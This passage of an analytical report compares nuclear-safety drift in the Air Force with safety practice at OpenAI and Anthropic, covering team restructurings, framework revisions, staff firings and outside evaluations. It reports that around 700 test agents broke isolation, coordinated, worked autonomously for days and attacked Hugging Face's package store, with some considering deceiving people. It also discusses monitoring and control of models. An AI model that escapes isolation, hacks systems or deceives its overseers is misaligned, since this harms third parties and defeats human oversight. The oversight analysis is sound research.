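The 2026 incidents exposed missing checks but gave little evidence of whether senior people at AI developers had turned their attention away from safety. The 2008 reviewers could answer that question about the Air Force from organization charts, personnel files and budgets. AI companies publish few such records, so outsiders rely on leaked memos, press reports, policy documents and former employees.

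Nearly all the evidence below is about OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Anthropic. It can't show whether attention is shifting at Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

### The nuclear warning signs, applied to companies

Safety at OpenAI has moved down by the Defense Science Board's main measure, the level of focus. In 2023 a cofounder, Ilya Sutskever, jointly led the Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI smarter than people. In July 2026 the chief research officer, Mark Chen, placed the safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Her title covers both, so the most senior person working mainly on safety is probably the head of safety systems, one level below her. That post already existed in 2024, so most of the drop came when Sutskever left. The comparison is loose because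 his team did long-range research and did not approve releases.

Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave up his oversight of safety a few months before the July merger. A chief executive never works mainly on safety, so the Board's measure would not capture this change. The change may still matter, because safety staff would have lost direct access to the person who can overrule everyone else.

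Anthropic promised in its first safety framework to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer, and GovAI notes that later versions up to 2.2 kept the promise. But formal posts may count for less at Anthropic because its founders hold so much of the power, and an organization chart would not show if they lost interest in safety. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's stock market filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that a special class of share will let the founders run the company more or less indefinitely. Together with employees, they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission.

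Staff numbers are mostly guesswork. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) roughly estimated in March that everyone working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight, which suggests a few hundred people. In *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), a former researcher said that nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of human-level AI had left. Neither figure is part of a series, and any count depends on who is included. The 150 or so product engineers whom Anthropic moved onto security, reliability and privacy in April would probably not be counted as safety researchers, though some of them may have done more to secure the company's systems than another researcher would have.

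Computing power is the closest thing AI developers have to the Pentagon's strategic forces budget. When OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in 2023, it pledged 20% of its computing power. The company later said the pledge was to AI safety work in general and covered a fixed amount, 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's computing power has since grown tenfold, that amount would now be 2% of the total. More recent evidence suggests that safety's share may have risen. OpenAI's new monitoring increases the computing power needed for its most capable training runs by about 20%, and Constantin reports that this monitoring is now mandatory for those runs. The two figures measure different things, and without yearly totals, outsiders cannot tell whether safety's share has grown or shrunk.

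Turnover at OpenAI is easier to see than vacancies. Johannes Heidecke left as head of safety systems in July after two years, and Saachi Jain became interim head while the company looked for a permanent one. Dylan Scandinaro, hired from Anthropic in February to run OpenAI's Preparedness team, kept that job for about five months. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) cites a count of 12 executives who had left by August, so safety posts may have been no less stable than others. But a team that keeps changing leaders loses knowledge, even if turnover is high across the company.

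Three of the signs that revealed the Air Force's decline seem to have no public equivalent at any AI developer: how much time staff spend on safety, how often they rehearse an emergency, and whether safety specialists are promoted as often as their colleagues. Companies could easily collect all three. Investigators learned what share of their time bomber crews spent on nuclear work by asking them.

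AI developers have many competing missions. According to The Next Web, Altman told OpenAI staff to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on the core ChatGPT business ahead of a stock market listing. It is unclear whether safety work counts as a side quest. OpenAI also closed its video app, Sora, under this policy. That left one fewer product needing attention, which could have freed some for safety.

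Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its listing, on October 26 and raised more than $81 billion the following month. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic must pay for these whether or not a model is ready for release, so the pressure to sell could outlast any one leader's good intentions. In Mowshowitz's reading, the filing also presents AI that improves AI as the core business plan, without which Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) publicizes a statement attacking Anthropic for racing to build something the company itself warns could escape human control. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*, a newsletter from the same organization, count more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates. The signatories object to the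 company's strategy, so someone could agree with them and still think that Anthropic's staff follow their procedures well.

In at least one defense case, however, a large customer did not get its way over a safety rule. When the Trump administration wanted Anthropic to remove guardrails from its models, the company refused, and the Pentagon labeled it a supply chain risk, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*.

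The Air Force's nuclear mission lost attention while it was shrinking, whereas AI developers are growing so fast that safety could gain people and money every year and still fall behind the work it is supposed to check. Anthropic's review of training environments fell behind this way in the spring of 2026, and a count of safety staff would not have revealed the problem.

### OpenAI's dissolved and disputed teams

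OpenAI has ended or reorganized a specialized safety team about once a year since 2024, sometimes more often.

| Team | Its task | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Controlling AI smarter than people | OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024, after both leaders left |
| AGI Readiness | Preparing for human-level AI | Ended in October 2024, when its leader resigned |
| Mission Alignment | Putting safety principles into daily practice | OpenAI disbanded the six-person team in February 2026, after 16 months |
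| Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks from models and designing safeguards | Reportedly disbanded in July 2026, which OpenAI denies |

Jan Leike, who led Superalignment with Sutskever, complained when he resigned that safety had come second to "shiny products". The pattern is less regular than it looks from the list, because the teams had very different jobs. Losing the six people in Mission Alignment may not have affected any model tests. Only Preparedness did work like the inspections and certifications at Minot.

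The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team and made senior staff in existing teams responsible for biological and cyber risks. OpenAI replied that the team still existed, with research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. The Next Web had repeated the report without first asking OpenAI for comment. It later observed that both sides describe much the same division of work. Engadget apologized for its story in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) and said it now understood that the only change was Scandinaro's removal as head.

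Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, that change is significant. Until July, one person's main job was to work out whether the company's models could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI named no successor in its reply. The leaders for each kind of risk report to Jain, whose job under Heidecke also included making models behave as intended. The Eighth Air Force similarly kept its name and its general while it took on other missions and the bombers' nuclear role became one of several duties.

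AI developers have good reason to spread safety work among the people who build the models. Chen told staff that safety should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. A separate team often sees a model late, when it is hardest to change and everyone is waiting. The Next Web adds that warnings sent to a central team can end up filed and forgotten, and that many security departments have moved their people closer to the engineers for this reason.

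According to The Next Web's report on the July merger, critics think that safety staff who answer to a research chief have less power to delay a product than staff who report directly to top leadership. A researcher who blocks a launch may be blocking the work of whoever decides on their promotion. And when each specialist looks at one kind of risk, a problem that spans several kinds may be nobody's responsibility.

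The attack on Hugging Face complicates both sides' arguments. Different groups at OpenAI noticed different parts of the agents' behavior in May and June, but apparently nobody put them together, as one might fear when responsibility is divided. But Preparedness was still a separate team with its own head during those weeks, and that did not prevent the failure, though monitoring test infrastructure may not have been the team's job.

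The nuclear record supports keeping specialists together, since the missile parts went to Taiwan after the Air Force had broken up the directorate that tracked them. It is less clear that specialists have to be separate from other staff, because the Navy's missile organization combined engineering and safety for half a century. A developer could put safety staff inside product teams but let someone outside those teams set the safety staff's pay and stop a release on their advice. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group comes closest to this, but it can only make recommendations.

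### What changed in the safety frameworks

Anthropic made the clearest retreat from a written rule on February 24, 2026, when version 3.0 of its framework dropped a requirement to pause training temporarily if the company's models outgrew its ability to carry out the safety procedures. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the 2023 version, which "implicitly requires" such a pause.

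The company's main reason was competition. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace. According to Firstpost, the company told Business Insider that it made the decision because of "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Chief science officer Jared Kaplan gave *Time* a similar explanation.

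Other parts of the policy became stronger. When Anthropic announced version 3.0, it said that it wanted more transparency and accountability in its decisions (Anthropic, 2026). According to AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026), the company now publishes a safety roadmap and a risk report every three to six months. The policy also provides for outsiders to review the reports. The public can learn more about a risk from these additions, but they don't oblige anyone to stop. The old rule was valuable mainly because it would have applied when stopping was expensive.

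Anthropic's argument about competitors has some merit, since a pause by one company does little if the others carry on. But this was equally true in 2023, when the company made the promise anyway. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises worthless.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change in October while answering a list of complaints from Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI. Calvin also objected to a second document, a weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding rules on how the company uses models internally. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei said both changes gave the company necessary flexibility. He pointed to safety measures that had cost Anthropic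 money, such as strict filters on biology questions and a delay to its Mythos model.

Those examples are a reasonable answer to the charge that Anthropic no longer cares, but a weaker answer to the charge that it loosened its rules, because a company that is careful at its own discretion this year can decide not to be next year. However, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April, after the promise was no longer in place, so its practice did not obviously get worse as soon as the rule was loosened.

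Revisions have also sped up. The changelog in Anthropic's current policy lists four versions in the 29 months before February 2026 and then five between February 24 and July 8. A company that was learning quickly would revise its policy often, but so would one that was relaxing its rules a little at a time. Somebody has to compare the texts to tell which is happening. Frequent revision also makes auditing harder, because decisions made on May 25 and May 26 came under different versions.

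By contrast, OpenAI's rewrite of its Preparedness Framework, announced on August 18, mostly strengthens safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* lists stronger monitoring throughout development, earlier alignment and security safeguards, and higher standards for scaling up the later stages of training. OpenAI announced no weakening. It was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, because its models were reaching the most dangerous levels the framework describes. In its post, OpenAI gave the Hugging Face incident, the preliminary findings about its Astra model and rapid progress in internal research as reasons for urgency.

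The new standards had some effect on the schedule. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* dates the restart of the company's largest training run to August 28, after the new requirements were in place, with some smaller experiments still on hold. That was ten days after OpenAI announced the rewrite. The requirements may have been nearly ready when it made the announcement, or the company may have been in a hurry. The dates alone are not enough to tell which.

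Barkett and colleagues' partial test is whether a revision follows new safety information or competitors' moves. OpenAI's rewrite passes. Anthropic's February change fails by the company's own explanation, although the company also claimed to have learned from more than two years of using the policy. The February change does not look much like organizational drift in the ordinary sense. It was one large step that Anthropic announced and defended in public, so people who think it was wrong are accusing the company of a bad decision rather than of drift.

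A less publicized dispute at OpenAI is closer to drift. The framework requires extra protection against models that deceive or work against their developers once a model reaches the "High" level for hacking and the company uses it heavily for internal research. In February, outside experts said OpenAI had skipped this protection for GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model to reach that level. OpenAI answered that the requirement applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and that this model had not shown it could. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reports that the critics raised the issue again in July, after OpenAI's agents had reportedly worked independently for days during the attack on Hugging Face. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, asked where the safeguards were now.

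OpenAI's reading in February may have been correct. The danger is that a developer makes a reasonable exemption for one model and then, out of habit, extends it to the next, which no longer qualifies. OpenAI has since acknowledged that it did not monitor the chain of thought in those tests as it did in its riskiest work. It could still argue that a test does not count as internal use under the framework. Several experts also told Nolan that the escaped models seemed to have reached the "Critical" level, at which the company must halt further development. In July, OpenAI did not answer the question of whether they had. Johnson conceded that the wording is open to dispute, because the threshold refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and the ones used in the attack may not have qualified.

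### What employees have reported

Complaints about pressure to release products predate the current models. People familiar with OpenAI told Fortune (2024) that relentless pressure to launch GPT-4o and o1 was straining the research and safety teams. Two years later, employees who had warned executives about unmonitored tests told the *New York Times* that the answer they got was about release dates. These similar complaints support the claim that commercial pressure affects safety work at OpenAI. They are also slight evidence against a recent decline, because people were already making much the same complaint in 2024.

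Some departures concern products more than catastrophic risk. In February 2026 an OpenAI researcher resigned over advertising in ChatGPT, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had fired a senior safety executive who opposed its plans for erotic content. According to KFGO, which summarized both cases, OpenAI said it fired her for discriminating against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false".

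In July, after the Hugging Face attack, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies, including 394 from OpenAI, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter calling for a way to slow the most advanced AI development so that safety work could catch up. Because so many signed a statement their employer might dislike, it would be hard to argue that staff in general have come to see the danger as normal. But a signature does not show whether the signer has seen anyone skip a check. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on September 9 over the risk of human extinction (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #81*) does not show whether he had seen this either.

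The most disputed case began at the start of October, when OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. The third, Jasmine Wang, had coined the term "pacing". All three gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in posts on X.

| Researcher | Work involved | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | Researcher's response |
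|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR, the outside investigator | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing the rules for it |
| Balesni | Seeking agreement among companies to keep models monitorable | Speaking too much to outside safety groups | He removed sensitive details, checked with his managers and shared no company secrets |
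| Wang | Co-led work on safety cases | Reading an executive's email | She had access for recruiting and had asked for its removal; she opened one sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes |

OpenAI has not published a detailed account of the firings. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company said the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, called this a "breach of trust" and denied that the firings were about "safety concerns or speaking out". In *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), the company says it found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the problem went beyond the researchers' contacts with an outside evaluator. In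 an internal memo that OpenAI gave to NPR, a research leader "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' recommendations and wrote that the company does not dismiss people for raising concerns.

The two accounts overlap more than their tone suggests. Wang agrees that she opened the email. Korbak and Balesni agree that they shared a good deal with outsiders as part of their work, but deny that this broke the rules. According to Korbak and colleagues, nobody had investigated an incident like this before and the company was developing its policies "in real time". If so, an employee and an executive could honestly disagree about whether a particular message was allowed. OpenAI says the policies are clear. It could support this by publishing them without discussing the individuals, though it may also have evidence about those individuals that it can't release.

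Some of the harm doesn't depend on who is right. The three wrote that if normal conduct one month is grounds for dismissal the next, everyone left at the company has to guess what is allowed. An employee who doesn't know why a colleague was fired may well stop emailing evaluators, even if the colleague was fired for something else. The three had an obvious reason to claim that the firings frightened people, and nobody has measured the effect. OpenAI would also want to know how large it is, since the company depends on staff to report what the monitors miss.

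The firings also removed scarce expertise. Korbak had been working out why Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than earlier models'. The three also had to deny leaking information for an article about that subject. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, shares the worry about unmonitorable models, so on this issue, at least, senior attention had not gone away. He and two of those fired were among roughly 40 people from several companies and institutes who wrote a 2025 paper warning that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile, according to The Next Web (2026) and the letter.

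### Who speaks and who stays quiet

People who leave a company in protest are a poor sample of its staff. Suppose that 10% of employees think safety standards are slipping, and that each of them is ten times as likely to speak publicly as a colleague who does not. Then 53% of the public accounts would be critical. If half the employees thought standards were slipping, the share would be 91%. Most accounts would be critical in either case, so a series of critical accounts is weak evidence of how many employees are worried.

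Other pressures discourage staff from criticizing their employer. Employees own shares that could become very valuable if the company goes public successfully. Until 2024, OpenAI had departing staff sign agreements not to criticize it, and some feared losing their shares if they refused. The company has since said that it never canceled anyone's vested shares, that it would not do so over such an agreement, and that it has changed its documents. Honest accounts also sound vague because ordinary confidentiality still applies. Former staff can usually describe a general mood but not the test result that caused it.

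Anonymous reports avoid some of these pressures but are harder for outsiders to check. OpenAI set up an anonymous hotline in 2024, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes three channels, including an anonymous line for reporting possible violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy. That line covers only what the policy promises, and since February the policy has not promised a pause. An employee who thinks Anthropic should have paused therefore has no violation to report there, though they could still use the company's general forum for safety concerns.

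Testimony is most useful when it is specific enough for later evidence to confirm or refute. The *New York Times* account included such a warning, about unmonitored tests, and OpenAI later acknowledged a gap of this kind in its report. Leike's remark about shiny products may be just as true, but it is too general to check against a log.

A safety climate survey would reduce the selection bias in staff accounts. It would ask all staff, including the contented ones, whether they could stop a run, whether they had seen someone skip a required check, and what happened the last time they raised a concern. No AI developer seems to have published such a survey. Missing data and low response rates made the Pentagon's surveys of nuclear guards unreliable, which suggests that a badly run survey would achieve little. But a developer has far fewer people to ask. If it asked them the same questions every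 year and let an outside body keep the answers, it would have dated evidence of change, which neither the companies nor their critics can now produce.

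## Outside assessments of AI developers: what auditors can see and change

Apart from a developer's own staff, the outsiders it lets in are best placed to notice when safety habits slip. They can examine a model, the company's written argument that the model is safe, or the staff's daily work. Organizational drift would appear mainly in daily work, but most outside assessments so far have examined models and written arguments.

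### Models, arguments and practice

OpenAI has supported independent evaluations of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside groups tested abilities such as deception, hacking and planning laboratory work. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists assessments from GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, most of which covered one or two models.

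An outside test of a model reveals little about how the company that developed it behaves. On June 26, 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. At about the same time, agents in one of OpenAI's own hacking tests were taking control of the company's internal package store. METR could hardly have noticed, because OpenAI had given it remote access to the model, a setup guide and answers to a questionnaire, none of which would have let it watch OpenAI's test systems. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve what METR published.

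METR has also tried to assess whole companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four developers shared their most capable internal models and described how they used and monitored AI internally. METR intends to repeat the exercise periodically instead of waiting for product releases, so the reports could eventually provide dated evidence of change. But the companies supplied much of the information and approved which confidential parts METR could disclose.

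A smaller exercise at Anthropic came closest to testing everyday safeguards. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Someone who attacks the monitoring directly doesn't have to trust the company's description of it, but this exercise tested only part of the system.

### Two disagreements over Anthropic's risk reports

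In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, automating research and development. METR reviewed that part of the report in May. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had access to five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

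METR decided that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey about how people used the model, and METR thought the survey had too few respondents, coarse answer options and poor framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

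METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests and the lack of any public report of such automation supported that conclusion. Someone who checked only the conclusion would have approved the report. This matters for drift because a company whose weak argument is accepted for a harmless model may use it again for a more dangerous one.

Anthropic's response was partly constructive. METR published its original review alongside an updated one, which anticipated changes to the public version of the risk report. For the next report, in August, Anthropic gave METR a private version and extensive internal data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but concluded that the company had plausibly already crossed its own early warning threshold.

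*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report, which differed in tone as well as detail. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

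The public wording has some support, because the numerical difference is trivial and Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. But a company can withhold a trade secret without sounding more certain in public than it is in private. Outsiders learned of the difference only because METR had read both versions.

### Six days at OpenAI and eleven weeks at Anthropic

After the attack on Hugging Face, two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research visited OpenAI to study the agents' behavior. They had planned to spend two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in the data, for a total of six days, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026).

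They found that roughly 700 agents, meant to work in isolation, had coordinated with one another. Nearly all had started with tasks from the same hacking test. The agents rarely seemed to try to hide from people. A few held back, including one that recognized the activity as malicious and stayed out, and another that vetoed a plan to deceive people into helping. These details gave outsiders a much better picture of the agents' motives than a list of broken systems would have.

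The investigation had severe limits, however. The investigators had seven agreed questions to answer about one week, July 7 to 13, although the agents had been misbehaving since May. They could not query the unreleased model behind most of the activity, which OpenAI said its own researchers could not query either. Because they had so little time, they used OpenAI's models to read the transcripts. OpenAI covered the cost, about $400,000 at list prices. They relied mostly on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the attack. In one case, an AI analyst failed to make clear that an agent's submission was malicious and deceptive. METR found no evidence that the analyst had done this on purpose, but using a developer's own AI to check its AI is an obvious weakness.

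METR had far more time at Anthropic, from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's best single measurement was a speedup of 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted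 for about 80% of the acceleration. The rough conclusion seems sound, but an outsider could not narrow it much further because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

A parliamentary committee could not see that evidence either. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic on November 27 about the report. White, who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, replied on December 4 in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). She refused to provide the full version or the missing material, saying that the information could help other AI developers move faster. She accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify.

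Her reason is serious, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could make the problem worse. It is a weaker reason for withholding the evidence from lawmakers, who could in principle read it in confidence. The details of the Minot flight are classified too, but the Air Force could not decide alone which officials saw them.

The METR team's stay amounted to about 140 person-days. The inspectors who gave the bomb wing at Minot a failing grade in May 2008 spent well over 1,000 person-days there. METR's team was small for the job, although the Air Force later found that more inspection is not always better.

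The investigation at OpenAI was about the agents' behavior, and the one at Anthropic was about the speed of research. Neither was about whether staff followed safety rules. Someone looking for organizational drift would have wanted the same access to ask who had skipped a check and whether people used to skip it.

### What the embedded evaluators may see and publish

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that each leading developer give embedded evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that the evaluators could report incidents and verify that staff followed safety practices. He committed Anthropic to doing this at once. Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on September 12.

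Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026, in Ukrainian) describes the main terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require redactions in set categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

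OpenAI followed on November 16 with narrower projects. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a study of whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* covers the quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception. The terms of three of the arrangements compare as follows.

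| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and length | Six people, ongoing | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks from early December |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents |
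| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to talk as they would to colleagues | Free discussion only with preapproved employees | Not comparable to an employee's access |
| Power to publish | No company veto; redactions in set categories | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable | Editorial control, with redactions, but nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |

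METR's first task at OpenAI is to look for misbehavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing monitors missed. METR can set its own priorities within that run. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work, because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers. He welcomes the program as a whole but argues that it does not meet Altman's pledge.

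Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks talking to employees helps outsiders find out what they have overlooked. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that if an employee who is not preapproved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

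The nuclear record supports Von Arx on this point. Investigators discovered the bomber crews' confusion by talking to them, and would probably have missed some of it if they could only interview crews on an approved list. An OpenAI employee who has seen a colleague skip a check may also hesitate to say so if the company will know about the conversation beforehand.

OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to meet more employees, and that it expects its relationships with them to deepen. Apollo also cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can verify it independently. A fair reason for this restriction is that one person's casual remark may be wrong. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

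*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Such a delay is standard for security flaws because early publication would help attackers. It is harder to justify for a finding that staff ignored a rule, because no attacker could exploit that finding. By the time it was published, the company could describe it as an old problem.

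Anthropic's arrangement looks clearly better as written, but it is too early to know how it will work. METR wrote that Anthropic could redact any nonpublic information from its November report, which is a far broader right than the October announcement describes. The assessment began two months before the announcement, so older terms may have applied. Even under the new terms, a redaction category such as model architecture could cover a lot of evidence about how fast research is moving.

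Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR can't be a real check on Anthropic because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Accountants who audit companies must meet much stricter independence rules.

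Anthropic compared its arrangement to bank regulators who keep examiners inside the largest banks. The access is similar, but a bank examiner has more power, because the examiner works for a regulator with legal authority and the bank can't dismiss them. METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic in both May and November, which is some evidence against the charge that it is too friendly. However, METR relies on continued access, which gives it a reason to be selective about which disagreements it raises.

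Anthropic has said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Its other main partner, the consulting firm Accenture, is too large to depend on Anthropic but fits this standard less well because it earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic announced that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation. Anthropic concedes that there is no settled way to pay for independent evaluation.

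*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said expertise and repeatable tests matter in addition to access. Repeatable tests matter most for detecting drift, because an assessor who asks different questions every year cannot tell whether the answers are getting worse.

### Whether companies act on what outsiders find

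The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) is the broadest attempt to find out whether assessments change anything. It collected 449 evaluation reports from March 2023 to August 2026 and identified 1,120 findings, 179 of which met its criteria for a significant risk. It found no specific and proportionate public response from the company to 154 of those 179 (86%). Governments had taken up 40 of a larger set of 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

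The 86% is closer to an upper limit on neglect than an estimate of it, because a response counted only if the company publicly described the fix and credited the finding. A developer that quietly repaired a monitor after METR broke it would count as not responding. If companies had quietly fixed half of the 154, the true response rate would be 57% instead of 14%. But the public can't tell a quiet repair from a report that nobody read. Air Force leaders welcomed recommendations and then let them lapse, which is a reason not to assume that companies made these repairs.

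Public rankings also put pressure on companies. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an edition of its AI Safety Index. A panel of outside experts graded seven developers using public documents and the companies' survey answers. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+.

An index like this makes it easy to compare companies' policies, but it reveals little about their habits. One survey question, for example, was whether companies had commissioned outside testing before release. OpenAI said it had for its o3 model, naming government institutes in the US and UK along with METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. Pattern Labs later renamed itself Irregular, the firm whose test environment gave Anthropic's and Meta's models internet access by mistake. It is reasonable to give companies credit for hiring an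 outside specialist, but a grader cannot tell from survey answers whether anyone checked the specialist's work.

### Legal duties that expose internal practice

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers of the most capable models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. From 2027, the office must publish an anonymized annual summary. If the definitions stay the same, these summaries could become the first long public series on AI safety failures, somewhat like the Air Force's inspection grades.

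But the definition is narrow. A loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and no one has reported either from the attack on Hugging Face. The attack might qualify under another clause, which covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. But that clause excludes tests designed to elicit such behavior, and it requires evidence of a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company could therefore have an incident as informative as the 2007 flight from Minot and not be required to report it to California.

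SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks when they report a serious danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company who can act on it. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel, give the person who reported a concern monthly updates, and brief senior officers and directors at least quarterly. This lets a warning reach senior leaders even if a manager doesn't want to hear it. The law doesn't protect reports to outside evaluators such as METR, so it offers little direct help in a dispute like the one over OpenAI's October firings.

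The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers more incidents. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to send a first report to the EU's AI Office within five days of learning of a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, even if the breach injured no one. They have two days if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted.

The code also lists signs of a healthy risk culture, including staff who can challenge decisions, enough independence for those who assess risks, and anonymous surveys showing that people feel comfortable raising concerns. Repeating such a survey with the same questions would supply some of the missing evidence on drift. But the code offers these signs as examples, and the company would run its own survey. Signing the code is also voluntary, and Meta declined to do so in 2025.

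### How the assessments compare with a good inspection

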